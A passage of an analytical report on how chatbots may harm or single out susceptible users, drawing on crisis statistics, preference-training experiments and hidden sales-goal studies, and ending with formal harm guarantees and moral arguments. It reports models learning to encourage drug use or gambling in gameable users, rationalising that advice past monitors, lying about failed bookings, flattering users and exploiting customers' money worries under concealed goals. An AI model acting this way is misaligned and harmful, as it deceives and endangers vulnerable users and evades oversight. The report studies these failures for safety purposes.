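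The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts: 17 per cent in the text, and 33.3 per cent in a chart and on the Moore and colleagues summary page. The lower figure may be a slip, because it nearly matches the 16.7 per cent of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence. Here too, raters confirmed only three of ten flags for facilitating violence.

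Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. They went on more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot implied that it was sentient. Moore and colleagues point out that these topics could either prolong conversations or result from heavy use. The chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so, which suggests that it was often following the user's lead.

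### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

A sample of people who reported harm cannot show how common such cases are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
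| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), which appeared the next day, put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. The share with signs of suicidal planning then corresponds to

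0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The same calculation gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Adding the groups together would count some people twice, because a user can belong to more than one. The weekly figures also don't give a yearly total, which depends on how many of the same people are in crisis from one week to the next.

Even large experiments would include few such people. If people with possible psychosis or mania made up the same share of participants as they do of ChatGPT users, Hackenburg and colleagues' sample of nearly 77,000 would have included about 54 of them.

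The estimates are very sensitive to false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Let f be the share of users that a detector flags, r the share of true cases that it catches, and e the share of other users that it flags by mistake. The true share p is then

p = (f − e) / (r − e).

OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of true cases its detector catches or the share of other users it wrongly flags. Suppose the detector flags 0.15 per cent of users and catches 80 per cent of true cases. With no false alarms, there would be 1.5 million true cases. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, there would be about 500,000. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

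OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 produced 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its own standards in these areas. In a test built from difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version met the standards 91 per cent of the time and the previous one 77 per cent. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of opinion. The company assessed the model's replies and did not measure what happened to users afterwards.

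### Claude conversations that could mislead users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for influence as well as distress. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They assessed whether each conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what a person really values or does next.

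One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild potential to distort beliefs, and confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them counts as severe. The researchers rated the user's vulnerability on the same scale, where severe means an acute crisis or an immediate threat to their safety.

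Each share in the table's middle column is the number of moderate and severe conversations used in the study's detailed analyses divided by 1.5 million, so it is approximate.

| What the raters looked for | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | 0.01–0.1% | about 0.5% | none found |
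| Distorted actions | 0.01–0.1% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |
| Vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% | about 2% | not applicable |

The last column includes people who cut off relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and people who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude most often agreed with what the user already believed, and the user then built on that agreement. Claude seldom invented falsehoods.

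About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The overall rate is therefore low partly because many people use Claude to write code.

These are shares of conversations, so multiplying them by the number of users would not give the number of people affected. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Those could involve 76,000 people, or far fewer people who each start many chats. Conversations per person varied widely in the Stanford study, where one participant supplied 984 and another supplied one.

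The Anthropic researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or different users may have started giving ratings.

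Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers then tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change how common disempowering replies were, so this scoring gave little protection.

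### Users who were already ill

Some of the people in these records were probably ill before they used a chatbot. In the Stanford logs, 15 of the 19 users had at least five messages flagged as reporting a mental disorder, and 16 had at least five flagged as expressing isolation. The disorder flag includes self-diagnosis and past illness, and raters confirmed only six of ten such flags. The researchers had no official diagnoses, and the flags do not show whether an illness began before or during the chats.

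*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports of harm, some first-hand and some from other people, and compares the users' baseline characteristics with the features of their delusions. Raters judged delusions to be present in 102 of the reports. A larger collection gives a better picture of who comes to harm, but it still lacks the users who did not. The relative risk for people with a prior illness is

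P(harm | ill) / P(harm | not ill) = [P(ill | harm) / P(not ill | harm)] ÷ [P(ill) / P(not ill)].

Reports of harm can help to estimate what share of harmed users had been ill before, but working out how much illness raises the risk also requires knowing how common it is among all users with similar habits. Suppose that 80 per cent of harmed users had been ill before. Illness would multiply the risk by 16 if 20 per cent of all users with similar habits had been ill, but by less than 3 if 60 per cent had been.

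A guarantee against manipulation still covers cases where the user had a prior illness. If a user with a history of psychosis would relapse with probability 0.2 after neutral replies and 0.5 after replies that endorse their delusions, the effect m is the difference, 0.3. The history matters because it changes both probabilities, but it lowers m only if the person would have relapsed anyway.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

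None of these studies can estimate m, because none observed what similar people did after neutral replies. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people includes some who were planning suicide before they opened ChatGPT and some whom it may have helped. The figure shows how many people in danger a guarantee would have to cover, but it doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT put in danger.

The Stanford logs at least show the order of events. The mistaken physics explanation came before the user's belief that they could see into the future. In another case, the chatbot dismissed articles that a user offered as evidence against their own beliefs. The chatbot therefore plausibly contributed. The logs are weaker evidence that the person would otherwise have stayed well, since someone at the start of a psychotic episode might have found confirmation in a book or an online forum. Dupré (2026), in *Huge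 Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes Moore's view that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

In the Anthropic study, conversations had disempowerment potential more often when the user seemed more vulnerable. Among conversations with that potential, signs that it had been realised were also more common for more vulnerable users. Both results would be expected if vulnerability made users more susceptible. But people in a crisis presumably talk more about relationships and health and less about software, so differences in topic could explain part of the pattern.

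### Cases that the classifiers missed

Sharma and colleagues found that their first filter, applied before the main rating, discarded just over 10 per cent of the relevant conversations in a test set. By design, the filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, although a person who wants to hurt someone may be delusional.

In more than 95 per cent of cases, the main rating was within one level of a human's. This is a weak check on the severe category, because a moderate conversation rated as severe would still count as agreement. The study's figures imply about 1,100 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs and about 6,000 with moderate potential. If the model had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, roughly half of the conversations rated severe would be mistakes. The opposite mistake would leave severe cases counted as moderate.

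Other cases are hard or impossible to detect from the text. Moore and colleagues note that people may use euphemisms for suicide, which automated tools can miss. Anthropic's researchers rated each conversation separately, so they could not see a belief that developed over weeks of short chats, or regret that a user never returned to express. For this reason, they treat their rates of realised harm as a probable lower bound.

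People who adopt a false belief are especially unlikely to report it as harm. Most of the Claude users who showed signs of distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, and users rated such conversations more favorably than average. The Stanford participants had come to see their experience as harmful or had drawn the attention of journalists. Someone who still believes that a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy has no reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots.

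## How AI systems come to single out susceptible users

A chatbot would harm susceptible users more than others even if it gave everyone the same replies. Susceptible users can also receive worse replies than other people, because a chatbot's replies depend on what each user has written and sometimes on stored notes about them. This can happen without anyone planning it if a company trains the chatbot on its users' approval or gives it a sales goal.

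### Why approval rewards unequal treatment

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. When paid raters supply these, the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge a reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users describe themselves in the conversations they rate, so a chatbot trained on their ratings can learn which tricks work on which kinds of people. Companies also get these ratings for free and can use them to see whether customers are pleased.

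Suppose a user wants to place one more bet. In this invented example, 80 per cent of ordinary users would give a thumbs up to an honest reply and 10 per cent to encouragement. In a small group of other users, 40 per cent would approve of honesty and 90 per cent of encouragement. If this group makes up a share p of all users, the chatbot's approval rate is

- 0.8(1 − p) + 0.4p if it is honest with everyone,
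- 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p if it encourages everyone,
- 0.8(1 − p) + 0.9p if it encourages only the small group.

When p is 2 per cent, these rates are 79.2 per cent for honesty, 11.6 per cent for encouraging everyone and 80.2 per cent for encouraging only the small group. Training would quickly eliminate a habit of encouraging everyone. But encouraging only the small group has a higher rate than honesty, by 0.5p, however small the group is.

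To collect this gain, the chatbot has to tell the two kinds of user apart. If a user belongs to the small group with probability q, encouragement earns more than honesty when

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q),

which means when q is above 7/12, or about 58 per cent. If 2 per cent of users belong to the group, the chatbot needs a clue that is about 69 times as common among them as among everyone else. If half of all users belong to it, a clue that is 1.4 times as common is enough. Being rare therefore protects people whose messages look like everyone else's, but not people who reveal a lot about themselves.

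Some users reveal in their messages that they may be easy to manipulate. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, one cluster of users called the chatbot "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions. The study doesn't show that Claude treated these users worse as a result, but such messages would give a system trained to win approval an obvious clue that they were susceptible.

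### Targeting after training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training alone would produce this strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In their therapy-style setting, a user describes a problem such as smoking, gambling or theft, and the model writes one reply.

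A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a profile and an opening message for each fictional user. Another copy of Llama played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs down. They then adjusted the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The adjusted model talked to new users, and the cycle repeated.

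The researchers call a user "gameable" if harmful behaviour can win that user's positive feedback. In the therapy-style setting, the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these simulated users gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful wishes. The other users' profiles suggested independence, and they didn't reward such replies. When every user was gameable, the model learned within a few cycles to encourage harmful behaviour. When only 2 per cent were, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving appropriate advice to the rest.

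One comparison tested a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model was given two versions of his profile, identical except for one detail. When the profile described him as too dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take the dose. When it described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, the model challenged the idea and discussed other ways to cope.

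The researchers also had this model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that looked only for openly hostile plans would have missed most cases.

"Gameable" describes how people rate replies, whereas "susceptible" describes how much the replies change them. In the therapy-style setting, the simulated user only rated one reply, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect m. In another setting, simulated users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying online gambling, and then acted. Training made the model leave out the drawbacks, and the users chose the harmful action much more often. However, the researchers had made that action lead to a good experience and better ratings, which they admit is unrealistic.

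### Clues that the model used

An AI system can easily single out a susceptible user if the user's profile describes them as gullible, so Williams and colleagues also tried other clues. In these tests, half of the users were susceptible to manipulation.

The researchers first removed the profiles. When the opening message still made the type of user fairly clear, the model learned to target gameable users even faster. When the message revealed little about the user, the model had trouble telling users apart after one message but not after two. In the hardest version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others. The second figure matters because imperfect targeting also harms some people outside the target group.

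In another version, users differed only in their favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because that description made it more careful at first. A model can therefore single out users by a trait that predicts who will reward harmful replies, even if the trait isn't a weakness or anything a reviewer would think to look for.

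None of these tests combined rare gameable users with subtle clues. The 2 per cent result relied on revealing profiles, and the tests with subtler clues had equal numbers of both kinds of user. The calculation above suggests that rare users with faint clues are the hardest to target, and Williams and colleagues expect the 75 and 20 per cent figures to change with the share of gameable users. A long conversation or a stored memory could make up for faint clues by supplying more of them.

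### Safeguards and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This helped little in the therapy-style setting, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the model trained on them. The filter often reduced harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the therapy-style setting, the filter caught most of the blatant examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

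In a setting where the model booked tickets with a faulty tool, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Adding the filter stopped these lies, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

Standard tests barely detected this behaviour. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a user's stated opinion changes a model's answers or its feedback on their work, and one test of toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, as it did for the therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users. Adding safety examples improved some models' scores without making the models much less harmful to gameable users.

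Targeting only partly explains why tests miss manipulation. The tests also often missed it in models trained entirely on gameable users, where training gave no advantage to being selective. Praising a poem too warmly and encouraging a relapse are apparently different enough that testing for one gives little information about the other.

The targeting result comes from a small 2024 Llama model and simulated users. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this kind of training, so the harm is not limited to Llama. But the simulated users rated replies as the researchers had instructed, so the experiment shows what training does if gameable users exist and doesn't measure how many there are. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, because training became unstable in longer ones.

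### Approval from real users

Users gave potentially disempowering Claude conversations above-average ratings, which suggests that real users sometimes reward replies that may harm them. But a thumbs up doesn't show that the user was tricked, because it may also reflect a genuine wish to defer to the chatbot, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters using feedback from real users of Meta's chatbot, who marked about 0.1 per cent of replies with a heart. They first trained a separate model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot on those predictions and on scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The version trained most heavily on hearts received 28 per cent more hearts than the version trained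 without them, or roughly 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000.

The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful. It also began saying goodbye too early, sometimes repeatedly, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Helpfulness scores fell by 16 per cent, and safety scores fell too. Users seldom gave hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, and filtering the training data hardly corrected this bias.

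Han and colleagues' study tests the incentive more than the targeting, because it didn't examine whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. But when feedback is rare, a small group can have a lot of influence. Suppose 2 per cent of users leave a heart on 3 per cent of replies, and everyone else leaves one on 0.04 per cent. The overall rate is still about 0.1 per cent, but the small group supplies 60 per cent of the hearts. If those users are also unusually lonely, the training data will mostly reflect what lonely people like to hear.

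OpenAI had trouble with user ratings in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

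The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Before release, the update had done well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had been trained to improve. In the betting example, selective encouragement would raise approval from 79.2 to 80.2 per cent, which would look like an improvement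 in such a trial.

OpenAI describes a general change in tone and doesn't report that GPT-4o singled anyone out. The incident is good evidence that user approval can push a major chatbot towards harmful agreement, but not that it leads to targeting. OpenAI also found that memory, ChatGPT's store of information about a user, made sycophancy worse in some cases. Memory could also supply the clues a model would need to target susceptible users.

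### Hidden sales goals

A chatbot can also single people out because of its instructions. Many businesses give their website chatbot a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that customers don't see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when these instructions include a sales goal and the customer reveals a weakness. The researchers tested 15 models in 540 everyday scenarios and collected 619,600 replies.

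Each scenario offers two options, such as a $420 refund or a $150 voucher for an airline customer. The researchers first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times without giving it a goal, and kept the scenario only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then told the model to get the customer to choose the other option. This makes it easier to attribute a change in the recommendation to the goal.

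Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. In one pair, one customer wrote that money was extremely tight, and the other that money was not an issue. Similar pairs covered distress, low knowledge and having nobody to talk to. Two language models judged whether each reply exploited the customer's statement. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the statement as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, decide immediately or stop asking others, but not if it only expressed sympathy.

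The measure of targeting is a *difference in differences*. If e is the share of replies that exploit the customer's statement,

τ = (e with goal, vulnerable − e without goal, vulnerable) − (e with goal, control − e without goal, control).

Suppose the goal raises exploitation from 4 to 24 per cent for customers short of money, and from 3 to 13 per cent for customers with plenty. Then τ is (24 − 4) − (13 − 3) = 10 percentage points. Subtracting within each group removes the exploitation that happens without the goal, and subtracting between the groups removes the increase that the goal causes in both.

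The table gives τ in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for nine open-source and six closed-source models. The "plain goal" instructions state the goal, and the "concealed goal" instructions also tell the model to hide it and write like a neutral adviser.

| Customer's statement | Open-source, plain goal | Open-source, concealed goal | Closed-source, plain goal | Closed-source, concealed goal |
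|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial strain | 10.4 (8.3 to 12.4) | 10.2 (8.5 to 11.8) | 9.0 (6.4 to 11.7) | 14.9 (12.7 to 17.3) |
| Distress | 6.7 (5.2 to 8.2) | 0.4 (−0.7 to 1.6) | 8.7 (6.5 to 10.9) | 7.0 (5.2 to 8.8) |
| Low knowledge | −3.4 (−4.5 to −2.3) | −0.7 (−1.6 to 0.2) | −6.8 (−8.1 to −5.4) | −1.5 (−2.4 to −0.5) |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) | −2.0 (−2.8 to −1.3) | −0.6 (−2.1 to 0.9) | −2.0 (−2.9 to −1.1) |

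With a plain goal, the open-source models exploited financial strain and distress more than their opposites. They exploited low knowledge less than its opposite, and having nobody to ask made no difference. Customers who lack knowledge or have nobody to ask may still be at risk, because τ only compares them with customers who say the opposite, and those statements can be exploited too. For example, a chatbot can tell someone who claims to know about cars that they hardly need an independent inspection.

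The weakness a model exploits also depends on its goal. When the goal was to get the user to choose a more expensive or faster option, the effect among the open-source models was 14.5 points for distress and 5.7 for financial strain. When the goal was to get the user to skip some protection, it was 1.7 for distress and 12.7 for financial strain. Someone with no money is unlikely to buy an expensive upgrade but may welcome a reason to go without a protection. One model told a waiter who was short of money to stop his ten-day course of antibiotics on the fourth day and save his earnings.

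Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of those exploited users' distress or financial strain to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1 per cent of replies under any instructions. GPT-5.4-mini, also from OpenAI, promoted the goal in 31.3 per cent of replies when it was plainly stated, but its effect for financial strain was −6.7 points. When told to sell a seat reservation, it advised a customer short of money not to buy one. Newer models are not always safer. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Google model in the study, had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for financial strain.

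Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote but not what customers did. They cite Akbulut and colleagues' finding that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. An effect of 10.4 points means about ten more exploitative replies per hundred, which could change many decisions or very few. The scenarios were also artificial, each with one message and one reply.

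### Limits of detection

An outside auditor usually sees the conversation but not the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues took replies that promoted an option and trained programs to identify the ones that exploited the customer's statement. The best program was right 79 per cent of the time when given only the reply, and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message. Language models without special training were right at most 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

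To test how much the customer's statement matters, the researchers replaced it with its opposite. This changed the judges' verdict on 4,226 replies. A program that saw only the reply could do no better than chance on these, because the reply was the same in both versions, while one that also saw the customer's statement was right 96 per cent of the time.

Detection was worse for vulnerable customers, who need it most. Depending on the weakness, a program that saw both messages missed 15 to 29 per cent of the open-source models' exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for control customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploiting someone involve many of the same words. Programs also did worse on a weakness that was missing from their training. In a more realistic mix, where only 9 per cent of replies were exploitative, one program missed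 about a third of the exploitative replies, and about a third of its alarms were false.

Tracing an exploitative reply to a hidden goal is harder still. When closed-source models were told to conceal the goal, programs trained on plain goals did barely better than guessing. Training on several styles of instruction helped considerably, but the programs still had difficulty with styles missing from the training. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a chatbot exploited a customer, but not that the company asked it to.

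### Tests on typical users

Suppose a chatbot sends everyone the urgent message about resigning. The message slightly raises even the engineer's chance of resigning, so a large test on engineers would detect a small effect. If the chatbot instead sends the message only to people who mention sleepless nights, and gives everyone else a neutral answer, the same test will show no effect, however many engineers take part.

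Testing a chatbot on a random sample of users helps only if the sample includes the people the chatbot targets. If they make up 2 per cent of users, a sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including none. A larger sample will include some, but averaging the results may hide the effect on them. A set of test questions with no personal details doesn't represent these users, however many questions it contains.

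Matched messages like those of Jiang and colleagues are a better test because they keep the request the same and change only what the user reveals. But the tester still has to guess which details matter. A tester who varied only distress, money, knowledge and isolation would have missed a chatbot that targeted people who like red.

A human model h therefore has to describe what a person reveals as well as how they respond. Two people might react identically to every possible message, but if only one of them mentions sleepless nights, the same policy can leave one unharmed and push the other into resigning.

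## Average, tail, subgroup and worst-case guarantees

A chatbot that singles out a few susceptible users may cause less harm in total than one that treats everyone alike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with a million users has to choose between two policies. Policy A makes 98 per cent of users 0.1 percentage points more likely to do something harmful, such as resigning with no other income, and makes the other 2 per cent 20 points more likely to do it. Policy B makes everyone 1 point more likely to do it. Policy A then leads to about

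980,000 × 0.001 + 20,000 × 0.2 = 980 + 4,000 = 4,980

additional harmful acts, and policy B to 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. B does about twice as much harm, but A does 80 per cent of its harm to one user in fifty. Which policy looks safer depends on whose effects the company averages together.

### Five guarantees compared

In the table, h is a user, E is an average over users, P is a share of users and τ is the cap. The last two columns give the lowest cap that each policy meets, with δ and α both set to 5 per cent.

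| Guarantee | Formula | In words | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[m(π, h)] ≤ τ | The average effect on all users is at most τ | 0.498% | 1% |
| Quantile | P(m(π, h) > τ) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of users have an effect above τ | 0.1% | 1% |
| Tail | CVaR_α[m(π, h)] ≤ τ | The average effect on the worst-affected share α of users is at most τ | 8.06% | 1% |
| Subgroup | E_g[m(π, h)] ≤ τ for every g in G | The average effect in every group g on the list G is at most τ | 20% | 1% |
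| Worst-case | m(π, h) ≤ τ for every h in H | The effect on every person covered is at most τ | 20% | 1% |

A is better on the average and the quantile, and B is better on the other three measures. The subgroup figure assumes that the company lists the susceptible 2 per cent as a group. If the company lists only men and women as groups, and the same share of each is susceptible, A's figure falls to 0.498 per cent.

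CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure that investors use for rare large losses. Under policy A, the worst-affected 5 per cent are 50,000 people: all 20,000 susceptible users and 30,000 of the others. They account for 4,000 + 30 harmful acts, and 4,030 / 50,000 is 8.06 per cent. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the general formula, which in the present notation is

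CVaR_α(m) = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(m − η, 0)] / α }.

Here η is a threshold, and the second term counts only the part of each effect above it. For policy A the best threshold is 0.1 per cent. Two per cent of users exceed it, by 19.9 percentage points each, so the result is 0.1 + (0.02 × 19.9) / 0.05 = 8.06 per cent. Developers like this form because they can minimise it in training without first identifying the worst-affected users.

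Which policy is better depends on α. When α is at least 0.02, the tail average of policy A is 0.1 + 0.398/α per cent. It falls from a maximum of 20 per cent at α = 0.02 to 0.498 per cent at α = 1, where it equals the ordinary average. The tail average of policy B is 1 per cent for every α. A is therefore better whenever α is above about 0.44, so a company that promised to protect "the worst-affected half of our users" (α = 0.5) would still choose A.

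### Which guarantees imply which

A worst-case guarantee implies the other four at the same cap, provided that H includes every user. It can also cover people who are not users yet. (If H includes every conceivable way of responding, though, the guarantee may forbid almost all influence.)

A tail guarantee implies an average guarantee at the same cap, because the average effect on the worst-affected users is at least as high as the average effect on all users. It also implies a quantile guarantee with δ equal to α, because if a share α of users all had effects above τ, their average effect would also be above τ.

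A quantile guarantee is much weaker, since it limits how many people a policy affects badly but not how badly. If A raised the risk of its susceptible 2 per cent by 90 points instead of 20, its quantile figure would still be 0.1 per cent. Quantile caps for separate kinds of advice also can't be added to get a cap for the whole chatbot. Suppose a chatbot's advice about money has the effects of policy A, and so does its advice about health, but the susceptible 2 per cent are different people in each case. With δ at 2 per cent, each kind of advice meets a cap of 0.1 per cent. But 4 per cent of users face a combined added risk of 20.1 per cent, so the chatbot as a whole meets no cap lower than that. Tail averages don't have this problem, because the tail average of a sum is never more than the sum of the tail averages.

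If no effect is negative, a guarantee on the average also limits the tail, because the tail average is at most the overall average divided by α. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) uses this inequality in its study of classification. For policy A, it gives a limit of 0.498 / 0.05 = 9.96 per cent, not far above the true 8.06. A company could guarantee a limit on the 5 per cent tail by capping only the overall average, but the cap would have to be one-twentieth of that limit.

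This link fails when some effects are negative. If a chatbot talks 10,000 users into resigning and 10,000 others out of it, its average effect is zero. Kallus (2022) argues in *What's the Harm?* that such a change is not harmless, and shows that even a perfect experiment usually cannot reveal how many people it hurt. A company can at least define its guarantee so that benefits don't cancel harms, by capping the average of max(m, 0) instead of the average of m.

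The tail guarantee has a second reading, which connects it to guarantees for groups. The average over the worst-affected share α equals the highest average in any group that makes up at least α of the population:

CVaR_α(m) = the maximum of E_S[m] over all groups S with a share of at least α.

The worst such group is formed by adding people in order from the most affected until the group reaches the share α, because each further person could only lower the average or leave it unchanged. (If people tie at the boundary, any of them will do.) A tail guarantee therefore covers every group with at least the share α of users, without anyone having to name the groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use this equality to test predictive models. They also suggest fixing the cap and reporting the smallest α at which the guarantee holds.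 For policy A with a cap of 5 per cent, the smallest α is about 8.1 per cent, so any group with at least that share of users has an average effect of 5 per cent or less.

Smaller groups can be much worse off than the tail average suggests. Policy A has an effect of 20 per cent on its 20,000 susceptible users, but it would still meet a cap of 10 per cent on the average effect for the worst-affected 5 per cent, because that average also includes 30,000 people it hardly affects. The problem is worse for rarer conditions, such as the suicidal planning that OpenAI detected in 0.15 per cent of weekly users. If a chatbot had an effect of 50 per cent on a group of that size and none on anyone else, the 5 per cent tail average would be only 1.5 per cent.

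A subgroup guarantee implies an average guarantee if the groups cover everyone without overlapping, but may not if they overlap. For example, suppose three users have effects of 10, 0 and 10 per cent, and there are two groups, each pairing the user at 0 with one of the others. Both groups average 5 per cent, but the three users together average 6.7 per cent. Including the whole population as another group solves this.

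### Moral arguments for each choice

Replacing policy A with policy B would spare about 3,800 susceptible users and harm about 8,820 other people. Philosophers have argued for decades about trade-offs like this, mostly in medicine and the distribution of wealth.

The case for A is that it leads to 5,020 fewer harmful acts, and each act is equally bad for the person affected. The economist John Harsanyi added an argument from self-interest in the 1950s. He reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being any member of a population would choose the arrangement with the best average. Such a person would face a risk of 0.498 per cent under A and 1 per cent under B, so they would choose A even if they cared about nobody else.

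John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses in this way ignores the distinction between persons. A patient may accept a painful treatment now to be healthy later, because the same person gets the benefit, but the susceptible users in the example bear a 20 per cent risk and get nothing for it. The objection's strength depends partly on whether susceptibility is lasting or temporary. People do not really have Harsanyi's equal chance if the same 20,000 are susceptible all their lives. They come close to having it if everybody spends about one day in fifty in a susceptible state, and A is then better for each person over a year as well as for the total.

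Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991) describes the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If each harm to a susceptible user counts as much as w harms to anyone else, the weighted total is 980 + 4,000w under A and 9,800 + 200w under B, so B is better when w is above about 2.3. A modest extra weight, such as counting harm to susceptible users double, therefore still favors A.

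Giving the worst-affected person absolute priority has consequences that few people would accept. A policy C with an effect of 19 per cent on everyone would lead to 190,000 harmful acts, but it would be better than A by the worst-case measure, because A's largest effect is 20 per cent. Harsanyi similarly objected to Rawls that anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. The 5 per cent tail average avoids this result, because it is 19 per cent for C and 8.06 per cent for A. This is a good reason to prefer a tail guarantee to a worst-case one when the cap has to be loose.

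The people a policy affects most are also not always the worst off. A rich and contented user who believes everything a chatbot writes may be in the tail, while a destitute user who ignores it is not. Li and colleagues present their tail measure as an application of Rawls's theory, treating a model's errors as something to distribute fairly. But Rawls ranked people by their overall prospects, including income and opportunity. The tail measure matches his ranking only where the most susceptible users are also the most disadvantaged.

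In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, comparing people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. A susceptible user can object that A exposes them to 19 points more risk than B. The strongest objection to B comes from an ordinary user, who faces 0.9 points more risk than under A, so the comparison strongly favors B. Scanlon gives the example of a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must interrupt the broadcast to free the technician, however many viewers this disappoints.

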